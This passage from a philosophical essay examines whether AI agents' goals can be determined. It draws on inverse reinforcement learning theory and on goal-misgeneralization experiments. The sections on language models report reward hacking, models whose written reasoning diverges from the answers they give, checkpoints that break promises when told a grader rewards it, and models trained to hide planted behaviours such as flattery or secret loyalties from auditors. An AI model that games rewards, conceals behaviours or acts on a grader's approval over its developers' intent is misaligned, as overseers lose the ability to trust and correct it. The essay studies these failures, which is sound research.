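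On the grid, a history of this kind would tie the mark to green through the reward program. It would also favor GREEN over SWITCH, because the program's code checks color but not grid size. The drawback, as with any appeal to a network's history, is that exact physical duplicates can differ in what they represent, though most teleological theorists already accept this. The mark's content would be determinate, but knowing it would not help the engineer predict where the agent will go.

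Cappelen and Dever also suggest tying the choice between theories of content to what the interpreter can come to know. An engineer who wants to predict what the position agent will do learns more if she is told that its mark means "corner". If she wants to know whether training did what she intended, it may be more useful to be told that the mark means "green" and is often wrong.

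## What theorems say about recovering a goal from behavior

An engineer who mainly wants predictions can set aside theories of content and ask which reward functions would make the behavior she observes optimal. Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early algorithms for the task and suggested using them to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing.

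Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) argue in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward is useful even when the policy is already known, because it lets us predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change. The engineer can't tell from a record of the grid agent's moves on 10 by 10 grids what it will do on a 12 by 12 grid, but she could work it out if she knew what the moves were for.

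The task has a trivial solution. If every move earns 0, then every policy earns 0, so every policy is optimal. The zero reward fits the grid agent perfectly, but it would fit an agent that walked in circles just as well. Ng and Russell noticed this and added further criteria. One was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. Another, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, was a penalty that favors rewards that are nonzero in only a few states. These criteria exclude the zero reward, but they don't help choose among GREEN, CORNER and SWITCH, which reward the same single cell on every training grid.

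### Potential shaping

A more interesting family of rivals comes from potential shaping, which Ng and two colleagues described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states in which a run ends. Then change the reward as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one, although the two can look very different.

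Suppose an agent can move left or right in a corridor with three cells, A, B and C. Moving left from A leaves it in A, and the run ends when it reaches C. Let R be 1 for arriving at C and 0 for every other move, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at A and 0 at B and C.

| Move | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 9 − 10 | −1 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 − 10 | −10 |
| B to A | 0 | 9 − 0 | 9 |
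| B to C | 1 | 0 − 0 | 1 |

R′ pays the agent 9 for retreating from C and fines it 10 for coming back, so it looks like the reward of an agent that wants to get away from C. But suppose the agent is in B. If it goes straight to C, it earns 1 under either reward. If it retreats to A and then goes to C, it earns 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 under R, and under R′ it earns

9 + 0.9 × (−10) + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

If the agent retreats to A and stays there forever, its total reward under R is 0. Under R′ it gets 9 for retreating and then −1 at every step after that. With discounting, those negative rewards add up to −9, so the total is again 0. Going from A to C is worth 0.9 under R and −9.1 under R′, while staying in A is worth 0 under R and −10 under R′. Moving right is the best policy in every state under both rewards.

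This works because the extra terms cancel. Each step adds γΦ(s′), and the next step, discounted by γ, subtracts it again. Over a whole run, only −Φ of the starting state is left, which the agent can't change. The cancellation doesn't depend on the corridor's layout, so shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as long as the discount stays the same. If the engineer built a door from A straight to C, the reward for using it would be 1 under R and 1 − 10 = −9 under R′. An agent in A would use the door under both rewards, since the existing route returns only 0.9 under R and −9.1 under R′.

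Economists have known about this limit for some time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it partly to econometric work from 2002, and explains that researchers in both fields handle it with a normalization, a convention for choosing one reward from each family. That is fine for prediction, but it doesn't show which reward the agent "really" has. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the same limit holds for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

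### What each kind of data leaves open

An engineer might also have other data, such as people's judgments about which of two runs is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what she could learn about the reward from unlimited data of each kind. It treats each kind of data as a function from rewards to observations. If two rewards lead to the same observations, no amount of that data can distinguish them.

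| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Action probabilities of a noisily rational agent | Potential shaping; redistribution |
| Total reward of each complete run | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every start; any change to unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every start; any change to unreachable moves |
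| Noisy comparisons of any possible stretches of behavior | Any change to impossible moves |

A noisily rational agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities set by a fixed formula. Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, if a slippery floor sends the agent to one of two cells with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same effect as rewards of 2 and 0, because both average 1.

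Noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. A judge who never makes mistakes reveals only which run is better. Under the standard formula, a noisy judge picks the better run 73 percent of the time when the total rewards differ by 1 and 88 percent of the time when they differ by 2, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how much better that run is. This works only if real judges err according to the formula, and Skalse and colleagues say that assumptions of this kind are unlikely to hold perfectly.

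GREEN and CORNER differ only in their rewards for unreachable moves, so no amount of data about complete training runs can separate them. Having a judge compare shorter stretches of behavior would help, because both stretches can begin with the green square in the bottom left. But the comparisons would reveal what the judge wants, which may differ from the network's goal.

The leftover ambiguity is often harmless. If the engineer wants to compute a good policy for the same corridor, either R or R′ will do, and Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are good enough for this purpose. They also show that the ambiguity can do serious harm when the environment changes. Suppose that moving right from A has always led to B, and the engineer rebuilds the floor so that it leads to C. The shaped reward above gives −9 for the move from A to C, but a reward that gives 1,000 or −1,000 would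 fit everything she saw in the old corridor equally well. More generally, they prove that whatever numbers we choose, some reward fits the old behavior and has those numbers as its average payoffs wherever the results of actions have changed.

### Several environments and discount rates

The obvious remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, distinguishes ambiguity that is only a matter of representation, such as doubling every reward, from ambiguity that better experiments would remove. An observer who could place the agent in any environment she liked would need surprisingly few of them, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. (Adding a constant to every reward also counts as harmless, but only where runs never end. If every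 move in the corridor earned an extra 1, the agent would do better to wander about forever than to reach C.)

Cao and colleagues show why observing an agent in one environment is not enough to recover its reward function. They assume that the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable, so it takes every action some of the time, and its probabilities show how much better it rates one action than another. In a world of 100 cells with four actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The four probabilities in a cell must add up to 1, so the agent's behavior gives only three independent numbers per cell, or 300 in all. The missing 100 are the values of the cells, or how much the agent can expect to earn starting from each one. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward function fits the behavior.

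A second environment adds 400 probabilities to match but only 100 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, at most one reward fits both, up to a constant. A second discount rate can have the same effect. In the corridor, if R′ stays the same and γ drops from 0.9 to 0.5, an agent in B gets 9 for retreating and loses only 1 in total by staying in A forever. That makes 8, compared with 1 for going to C, so it retreats. An agent with reward R still goes to C, so the lower γ distinguishes two rewards that produced the same behavior at 0.9.

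This result is consistent with the earlier one, that shaping leaves optimal behavior unchanged in every environment, because Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the current state and the action. Shaping adds a term for the state that the action leads to. If the engineer changes where an action leads, the shaped reward for that action has to change as well, and by their definition it is then a different reward. If rewards may depend on the next state, no number of environments will separate R from R′ at a single discount rate, but the same behavior will also be optimal under both in every environment.

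A more serious problem is that an observer has to know the discount rates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy example with two experts whose discount rates are unknown. For every pair of rates the researchers tried, some reward reproduced both experts' behavior, and about 40 percent of these rewards generalized poorly to new tasks. Small errors in the measured probabilities can also produce large errors in the reward if the two environments are too similar.

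Recent work often aims to recover something less than the exact reward, which is sensible for an engineer who wants to predict what her agent will do. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward learned in several sufficiently different environments can transfer to new ones even if it has not been fully identified. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks only for a reward that preserves the players' strategic behavior, and finds that even this can be impossible to recover when the observer sees a single pair of policies.

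### Planners and rewards

So far, the agent has been good at getting what it wants, or bad at it according to a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They had human beings in mind, who make systematic mistakes. In their account, a planner is a function p that turns a reward R into a policy π:

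p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both p and the reward R.

Suppose that an agent goes straight to the green square on every grid it can take in. At least three pairs fit:

- A rational planner with the reward GREEN. The agent wants to reach the green square and is good at it.
- An anti-rational planner with the reward −GREEN. The agent wants to avoid the green square, and always does what is worst by its own standard.
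- An indifferent planner with the reward 0. The agent wants nothing, and makes these moves regardless.

We could add many more pairs, because for any reward there is some planner that turns it into this policy. All three pairs predict the same move on every grid, so no experiment would let the engineer tell them apart, whereas an experiment could settle the disagreement between GREEN and CORNER.

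The difference between the pairs still matters to someone who wants to help the agent. A helper who accepts the first pair will clear the way to the green square, and one who accepts the second will build a wall around it. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about how badly a helper can do if he has no idea what the reward is. Whatever he does, there is some reward for which he falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

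### Whether simplicity selects the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair won't reliably identify the right one, though most people would say that the first pair is obviously the simplest. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has two parts.

The first part is a proof that starts with the shortest program for any planner-reward pair that fits the policy. A few extra symbols make that program run the planner on the reward, which yields the policy, and a few more turn the policy into an indifferent planner, so the indifferent pair is never much longer than the shortest pair. Similarly, two minus signs turn any pair into its anti-rational twin, so the twin is about as simple as the original. Counting running time as well as length doesn't change this much, because an indifferent planner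 takes no longer to run than the policy does.

The second part is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the intended pair, the one that matches our own judgments of what a person wants and where she goes wrong, is much longer than the shortest pair. It has to specify every bias in detail, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a bias, and judgments about that differ between cultures and even within one person from day to day. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

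The argument depends on the conjecture because a pair that is "not much longer" can still be much less probable. Suppose the shortest pair is the intended one, at 1,000 bits, and the indifferent pair takes 20 bits more. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so it would favor the intended pair by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The proof doesn't rule out this case. The amount of detail in human biases doesn't rule it out either, since the policy contains all of their effects too, and the shortest way to generate the policy might be to run a biased planner on a reward.

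Whether the conjecture is true probably depends on the agent. For an agent that follows the green square on every grid, the shortest program may well find the square and plan a route to it. The indifferent pair would then have to contain that program plus a wrapper, and simplicity would favor the intended pair. A human brain is much less likely to divide neatly into a planner and a reward. If it doesn't, the shortest program for a person's behavior won't mention what she wants, and somebody will have to decide which parts of it to count as wanting. Here the point about varying human judgments seems to me*—*

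though it is no proof*—*a strong one.

The anti-rational twin is harder to dismiss for its length. It adds only two minus signs, and it would be the shorter of the two in a language whose basic operation was to find the lowest number instead of the highest. The real objection comes from Lewis's Rationalization Principle, since a desire to avoid the green square gives the agent no reason to run to it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles normative assumptions and say we can't deduce them from observation. Lewis would agree, but he would add that this one is part of what "wanting" means.

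More than one pair of reward and planner can still satisfy his principle. If the agent runs to the corner only on large grids, the reward SWITCH with a perfect planner and the reward GREEN with a planner that fails on grids larger than 10 by 10 both give the agent a reason for what it does, and neither pair is clearly simpler.

Looking inside the agent may help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, and he has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps she loves him, wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her action is the same either way, but one algorithm would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's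 behavior. We could tell which algorithm she was running if we knew which of her inner states represented the cards and which represented Bob, but finding that out is again the problem of determining content.

### From rewards to goals

Not every theorem about rewards is a theorem about goals. R and R′ are different rewards, but they rank everything the agent could do from a given cell in the same order. If a goal is defined by the outcomes the agent is trying to bring about, R and R′ describe the same goal. GREEN and CORNER are different goals, and the engineer can distinguish them by moving the square. The anti-rational twin is a third kind of case, because it reverses what would count as success but never shows up in the agent's behavior.

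Finding a reward for which an agent's policy is optimal does not show that the agent has a goal. Every policy is optimal for a reward that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for doing anything else. This includes the policy of an agent that walks into walls.

The negative results also don't establish indeterminacy. Each shows that several rewards fit a particular kind of data. To conclude that there is no fact about which reward the agent has, we would need to assume that nothing outside the data is relevant. Someone who thinks that goals consist in behavior can assume this for the planner-reward pairs, which agree on all behavior, but someone who thinks that Alice's algorithm matters cannot.

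The positive results are also conditional. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is unique if it exists, but it may not exist. An engineer who watches her agent in two environments might find that no single reward makes its behavior optimal in both. The agent may have no stable goal, or it may have one and pursue it badly in one of the environments. The theorem can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it assumes that the agent makes no such mistakes.

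## Training experiments with goals that coincide

An engineer can train an agent in an environment where two goals require the same moves, then change the environment so that they require different ones and see what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues ran the first demonstrations of this kind with deep reinforcement learning, and researchers have since run similar experiments with language models.

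### CoinRun and its relatives

In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

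The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. A share of 2 percent made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares increased this further. The training reward didn't guarantee this result, because an agent could have earned just as much by going for the coin in levels like those few and running right in all the others. The agent that ran to the corner of the maze instead of the cheese was harder to change. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

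In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Training had rewarded color and shape equally, so this is a failure only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, and when that ratio was reversed, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

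The CoinRun agent may have been heading for the end wall rather than simply running right. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But their training method also produces a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. So the agent's moves and the critic's estimates point to different goals, running right and reaching the wall, and neither is getting the coin.

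### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent still acts capably in a changed environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimizing a different reward. An agent that gets stuck also earns little, but that is a failure of capability.

They make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path: it was produced by something pursuing a reward, or by a "device", meaning a policy with no goal. Behavior counts as goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward and the path is more probable under the first explanation than under the second. On a small grid, a policy that went to where the goal used to be was counted as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, while one that got stuck when it started from a new cell scored about 0.07. The calculation allowed one possible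 reward for each accessible square, so it could show that a path had a destination but could not represent SWITCH.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the definition of the term to systems trained without reinforcement learning. They also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little more tuning would make it perform the task well. They do not require that the system represent a goal internally, and they accept that several goals may be consistent with the same behavior.

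One example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Its prompt contained ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" It behaved as though its goal were to ask at least one question before answering.

Another agent trained by Shah and colleagues collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Its training runs were so short that monsters were almost always around. In longer runs, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, though it still collected some apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters. This summarizes how much of each the agent collects, but it is less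 clear that the agent has a single goal halfway between the two.

### Which motive a language model learns

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a counterpart of CoinRun from math problems. Each training question had four options and the right one was always A, so solving the problem and picking A earned the same reward. They then tested models with the options shuffled. A small Qwen2.5 model picked A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right, while the same model got 67 percent right when trained on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger than several of the models tested, picked A 94 percent of the time.

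Some of these models worked out the right number in writing and then picked A anyway. For one Qwen2.5 model, another language model used as a judge found this on 66 percent of the test questions, although a cruder check that only compared numbers found it on 19 percent. The reward had depended on the chosen letter and the format of the answer, not on the reasoning. As with the critic in CoinRun, interpreters who look at different parts of the output will attribute different goals.

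Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to choose in advance which motive a model would learn. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A model with the Charter motive follows rules about qualifications and whose turn it is, and these rules don't involve cost. A model with the Coin motive picks the cheapest crews. The researchers first trained each model on documents about dispatchers with one of these motives, then on 8,192 assignments for which both motives lead to the same answer. In later cases where the motives conflicted, the model trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 90 percent of the time, and the model trained on the Coin documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

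The same ambiguous examples can therefore produce either motive, depending on what came before them. But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the opposite motive, the figures fell from 90 to 13 percent and from 92 to 46 percent. In conversation, the first of these altered models still endorsed the Charter about as often as before. With a different model, the researchers used reinforcement learning without written reasoning in place of the worked examples, and the Charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points. Most conditions had a single training run, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

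The altered Charter model followed the Charter less and less as the Charter's choice became more expensive. A pure Coin model would take the cheapest crew however small the saving, and a pure Charter model would ignore the price. The altered model therefore doesn't seem to have simply exchanged one motive for the other. "Follow the Charter unless it costs too much" seems to fit it better than either motive the experiment was built to separate.

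### Changing beliefs instead of surroundings

Some goals earn the same reward in every training environment, so training in a wider range of environments won't separate them. For example, a language model might aim to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward. Both goals earn full reward as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior and the model knows this.

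This is again Davidson's problem of belief and desire. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) approach it by manipulating a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps what the grader rewards and what the leadership prefers. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise.

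The researchers applied the method to versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, saved during training but before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 percent. As training progressed, the model's behavior came to depend much more on what the documents said the grader rewarded.

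The test assumes that the documents changed the models' beliefs but not their motives, which may not be quite true. In the earlier version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that mentioning honesty so often made it more prominent. A difference between two matched sets is still good evidence, since both mention honesty. But their definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

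### Finding a planted behavior

The researchers in all these experiments knew which goals to compare, but an auditor usually doesn't. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator could discover a behavior that nobody had told it about. They produced 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or having a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to them.

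The investigator, also a language model, questioned a target and wrote ten guesses. It succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess captured the designers' description. It made 16 separate attempts on each target with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote varied passages for the target to continue.

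For some behaviors, the attempts agreed closely. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified the animal welfare behavior in 60 of 64 attempts. It would presumably have described a target that flattered people differently, so the agreement reflected something in the targets. But this doesn't show that each target had one determinate goal. The description "flatters users" could fit a model that flatters users, a model that wants users to feel good, or a model that flatters users except in some situation that no attempt reached.

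Quine's linguists might likewise all write "rabbit" because they all grew up speaking English. The shared vocabulary in this experiment has an obvious source, since one of Anthropic's Claude models generated the demonstrations of the planted behaviors and another did the investigating. The best tool also helped most with targets that had learned their behavior from written descriptions of it, perhaps because those targets had picked up the wording. Such agreement is good evidence that a description is useful, but much weaker evidence about whether a rival description would have done equally well.

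### Rivals that nobody tested

Each of these tests separates only the goals that its designers thought of. Langosco and colleagues thought of the wall and built a test for it. Mishra and colleagues say their models learned to favor a position, but option A was also first on the list, so a preference for the letter would have produced the same scores. They could separate the two preferences by relabeling the options.

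This approach can't deal with every quus-like goal, because some differ from running right only on levels longer than any the researchers try. To automate the search for informative tests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training that minimizes an agent's worst regret, the largest gap on any level between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. On the grid, this would give more weight to levels where the green square is out of the corner. They report promising results but not complete prevention of unintended goals, and the method can search only among levels the program can generate.

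### The reply from inductive bias

One objection to testing for such rivals is that training rarely produces them. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that the data given to any learner, human or machine, fit many solutions, so the learner needs inductive biases, the factors that make it more likely to learn some solutions than others. Researchers can measure these biases. For example, *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes training language models on text that fits several grammar rules to find out which rule they tend to learn.

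In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope dispute the argument that training will probably produce schemers because more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training. They reply that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalize. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems out of 100 million. The number of functions that get all 992 right is more than 430 million digits long, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems. The functions include a version of quus, but networks trained this way do not learn it and instead generalize to new sums.

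Ordinary training can produce networks that generalize well even though networks can also represent functions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers to fail on new cases. These classifiers were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on anything else, while ordinary training reached 98.5 percent on new cases. The failing classifiers' weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

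That is strong evidence against SWITCH, especially since networks tend to favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. It is much weaker evidence against CORNER. The addition network faced new sums of a familiar kind, whereas the CoinRun agent faced an unfamiliar kind of level, where its biases led it past the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents learn to be simpler than the intended goal or to bring reward more often. According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. Whether it does in a given case must depend on something other than the reward.

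A small model of training shows how a bias can decide between goals that earn the same reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a system as a mixture of fixed policies and let training adjust only the share of each. Suppose the grid agent starts by heading for the corner on 30 percent of runs, heading for the green square on 20 percent, and wandering about for no reward on the rest. If each success earns 1, the average reward is 0.5. A number attached to each policy determines its share, and training raises that number at a rate equal to the share times the policy's advantage over the average:

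corner: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15

green: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10

Both policies become more likely as wandering becomes less likely, but the corner policy's probability rises faster, and the ratio between the two keeps growing as long as the agent sometimes wanders. Training amplifies the agent's initial preference for the corner, even though the reward never favored it.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that comes close to consisting of fixed policies, though no real network does. It answered as "Alice", who solves questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, it always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero, even though the questions were the same apart from the label.

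Inductive bias can therefore greatly reduce the engineer's uncertainty, at least about quus-like rivals that call for different behavior, but it doesn't reduce indeterminacy. A bias makes some networks more likely than others, so it can make an agent that runs to the corner only on large grids very unlikely. If she gets one anyway, "SWITCH" and "GREEN with mistakes" both describe the same trained network, so the bias makes neither description more probable than the other. The same is true when a network can be described either as pursuing GREEN or as the anti-rational twin of an agent that does.

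The bias can't determine which of two goals a network has if both call for the same moves on every grid the network can take in. Training scores only moves, so the two goals are equally easy to learn. This limits the proposal that a network has whichever goal, among those that fit its behavior, is easiest for networks of its type to learn. The proposal resembles Lewis's appeal to naturalness, with the advantage that its standard comes from the network and not from physics.

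This would not trouble Belrose and Pope, since they treat talk of goals as a way of summarizing behavior. They offer the best available reason to expect a network to behave well on new cases, and they accept from the start that its goal is indeterminate.

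## Telling a mistake from success at a different goal

An engineer who treats a goal as a summary of behavior still needs a way to tell which runs are mistakes. When her agent runs to the corner of a 12 by 12 grid, she has to decide whether the run is a failed attempt at GREEN or a successful attempt at SWITCH. She faces this kind of choice with every failure, because whenever an agent misses one goal, its actions achieve some other goal.

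Nobody disputes what 68 + 57 comes to, whereas people can argue about what a maze agent was supposed to do. So if we still can't tell whether a network is adding badly or doing a different task well, the uncertainty doesn't come from a vague assignment.

### Addition beyond the training lengths

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, compare a network's training data to the finite list of sums that Kripke's woman has done. In their view, high accuracy on new test cases only makes the list longer. They expect a model that has acquired the rule to apply it to longer numbers too, or at worst to lose accuracy gradually as it runs short of memory or precision.

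They trained six language models, with about 125 million to 7 billion weights, on additions with numbers up to a set length. They then tested the models on longer numbers. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for each of four models.

| Model and method | Longest training numbers | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, plain text | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
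| SmolLM-135M, number codes | 6 digits | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, text plus number codes | 15 digits | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, text plus number codes | 20 digits | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column labels | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
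| Lucie-7B, text plus number codes | 30 digits | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The table includes three of the six remedies they tried. One replaced each number in the text with a single code for its value, another kept the text and added the code to it, and a third labeled each digit with its column. They tested the other three on a different task, deciding whether every number in a sequence is positive. These remedies were stating the rule in the prompt, training networks on the intermediate steps, and changing the formula a network uses to weigh earlier parts of its input. Stating the rule and training on the steps both helped, but accuracy still collapsed on long enough sequences.

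Barman and colleagues infer that the models had learned regularities tied to the training lengths and not the rule for addition. They say the choice between plus and quus predicts the collapse in accuracy on longer numbers. But Kripke's argument doesn't predict this, because the skeptic would raise the same doubt about someone who got every sum right for the rest of her life. The experiments show that accuracy on short numbers did not reliably indicate accuracy on long ones. That is a finding about induction, and it doesn't settle whether the wrong answers were mistakes in addition.

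### A rule without the means to carry it out

A person can know how to add and still get sums wrong because she is tired or has no paper. Linguists call what she knows her competence and what she does on a given occasion her performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies this distinction to language models and defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. In one of its examples, a model assigns a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". It may do worse when someone asks it which sentence is better English, because that question also requires an explicit judgment about grammar.

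Random slips can't explain the collapse in the table. A network that knew the rule and got one digit in 200 wrong would be right on about 93 percent of 15-digit sums and 92 percent of 17-digit ones. But a fixed limit could. A clerk who adds perfectly, but only on a form with 15 columns, would fail just as suddenly at 16. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar point about models that miscount the letters in "strawberry". They receive the word in chunks, so the failure is closer to a problem with perception than with reasoning.

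The column labels suggest that a limit of this kind affected Qwen3-0.6B. The labels contain no instructions for carrying, yet accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer rose from zero to 34 percent with them. But the researchers trained the network with labels separately from the one without, so its success doesn't show that the one without labels already knew how to add. When they added number codes to Llama-3.2-1B, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from the network's activations with 85 percent accuracy, up from 13 percent, though the network still failed on longer numbers. The researchers admit that they did not fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to add them.

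Their test of abstraction fits the competence reading better than it fits their own reading. They gave ten models 214 word problems, such as one about a woman who has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. A model had to write a general formula, here (a − b − c)d, and then apply that formula to a new story with new numbers. Two Qwen3 models were about equally good at solving the new problems directly (92 and 90 percent), but when they used their formulas, the larger got 87 percent right and the smaller only 72. The larger model wrote 191 correct formulas and applied 181 of them correctly. When the largest number in each story had 13 digits, it applied only 90 of 191 correctly. The formulas were as good as before and only the calculation was harder, so it seems natural to say that the model had the rule and made mistakes in carrying it out.

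To test recursion, they gave the models a rule for adding one column at a time and asked for every intermediate step. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90 percent of 5-digit pairs and 39 percent of 35-digit pairs. That is not far from the 48 percent expected at 35 digits if it made random slips at the same rate per digit as it did at 5. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 percent to zero, while a constant error rate would have given 25 percent.

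Qwen3-32B's written steps were mostly wrong even when its answers were right. With 5-digit numbers, only 24 of its 90 correct answers came with entirely correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote 0 as the next digit at every step and then gave the correct answer, 96460. Barman and colleagues conclude that a correct sum doesn't show that the model applied the rule. That is right about the rule they supplied, but the model may have added in some other way that its written steps don't show. They also switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, so the results don't show what these models can do with more computation.

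### A network whose algorithm is known

If researchers knew how a network computed its answers, they might be able to tell which answers were mistakes. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm used by small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

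The network treats numbers as rotations around a circle. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarizes the result, for inputs a and b it computes

cos(ω(a + b − c))

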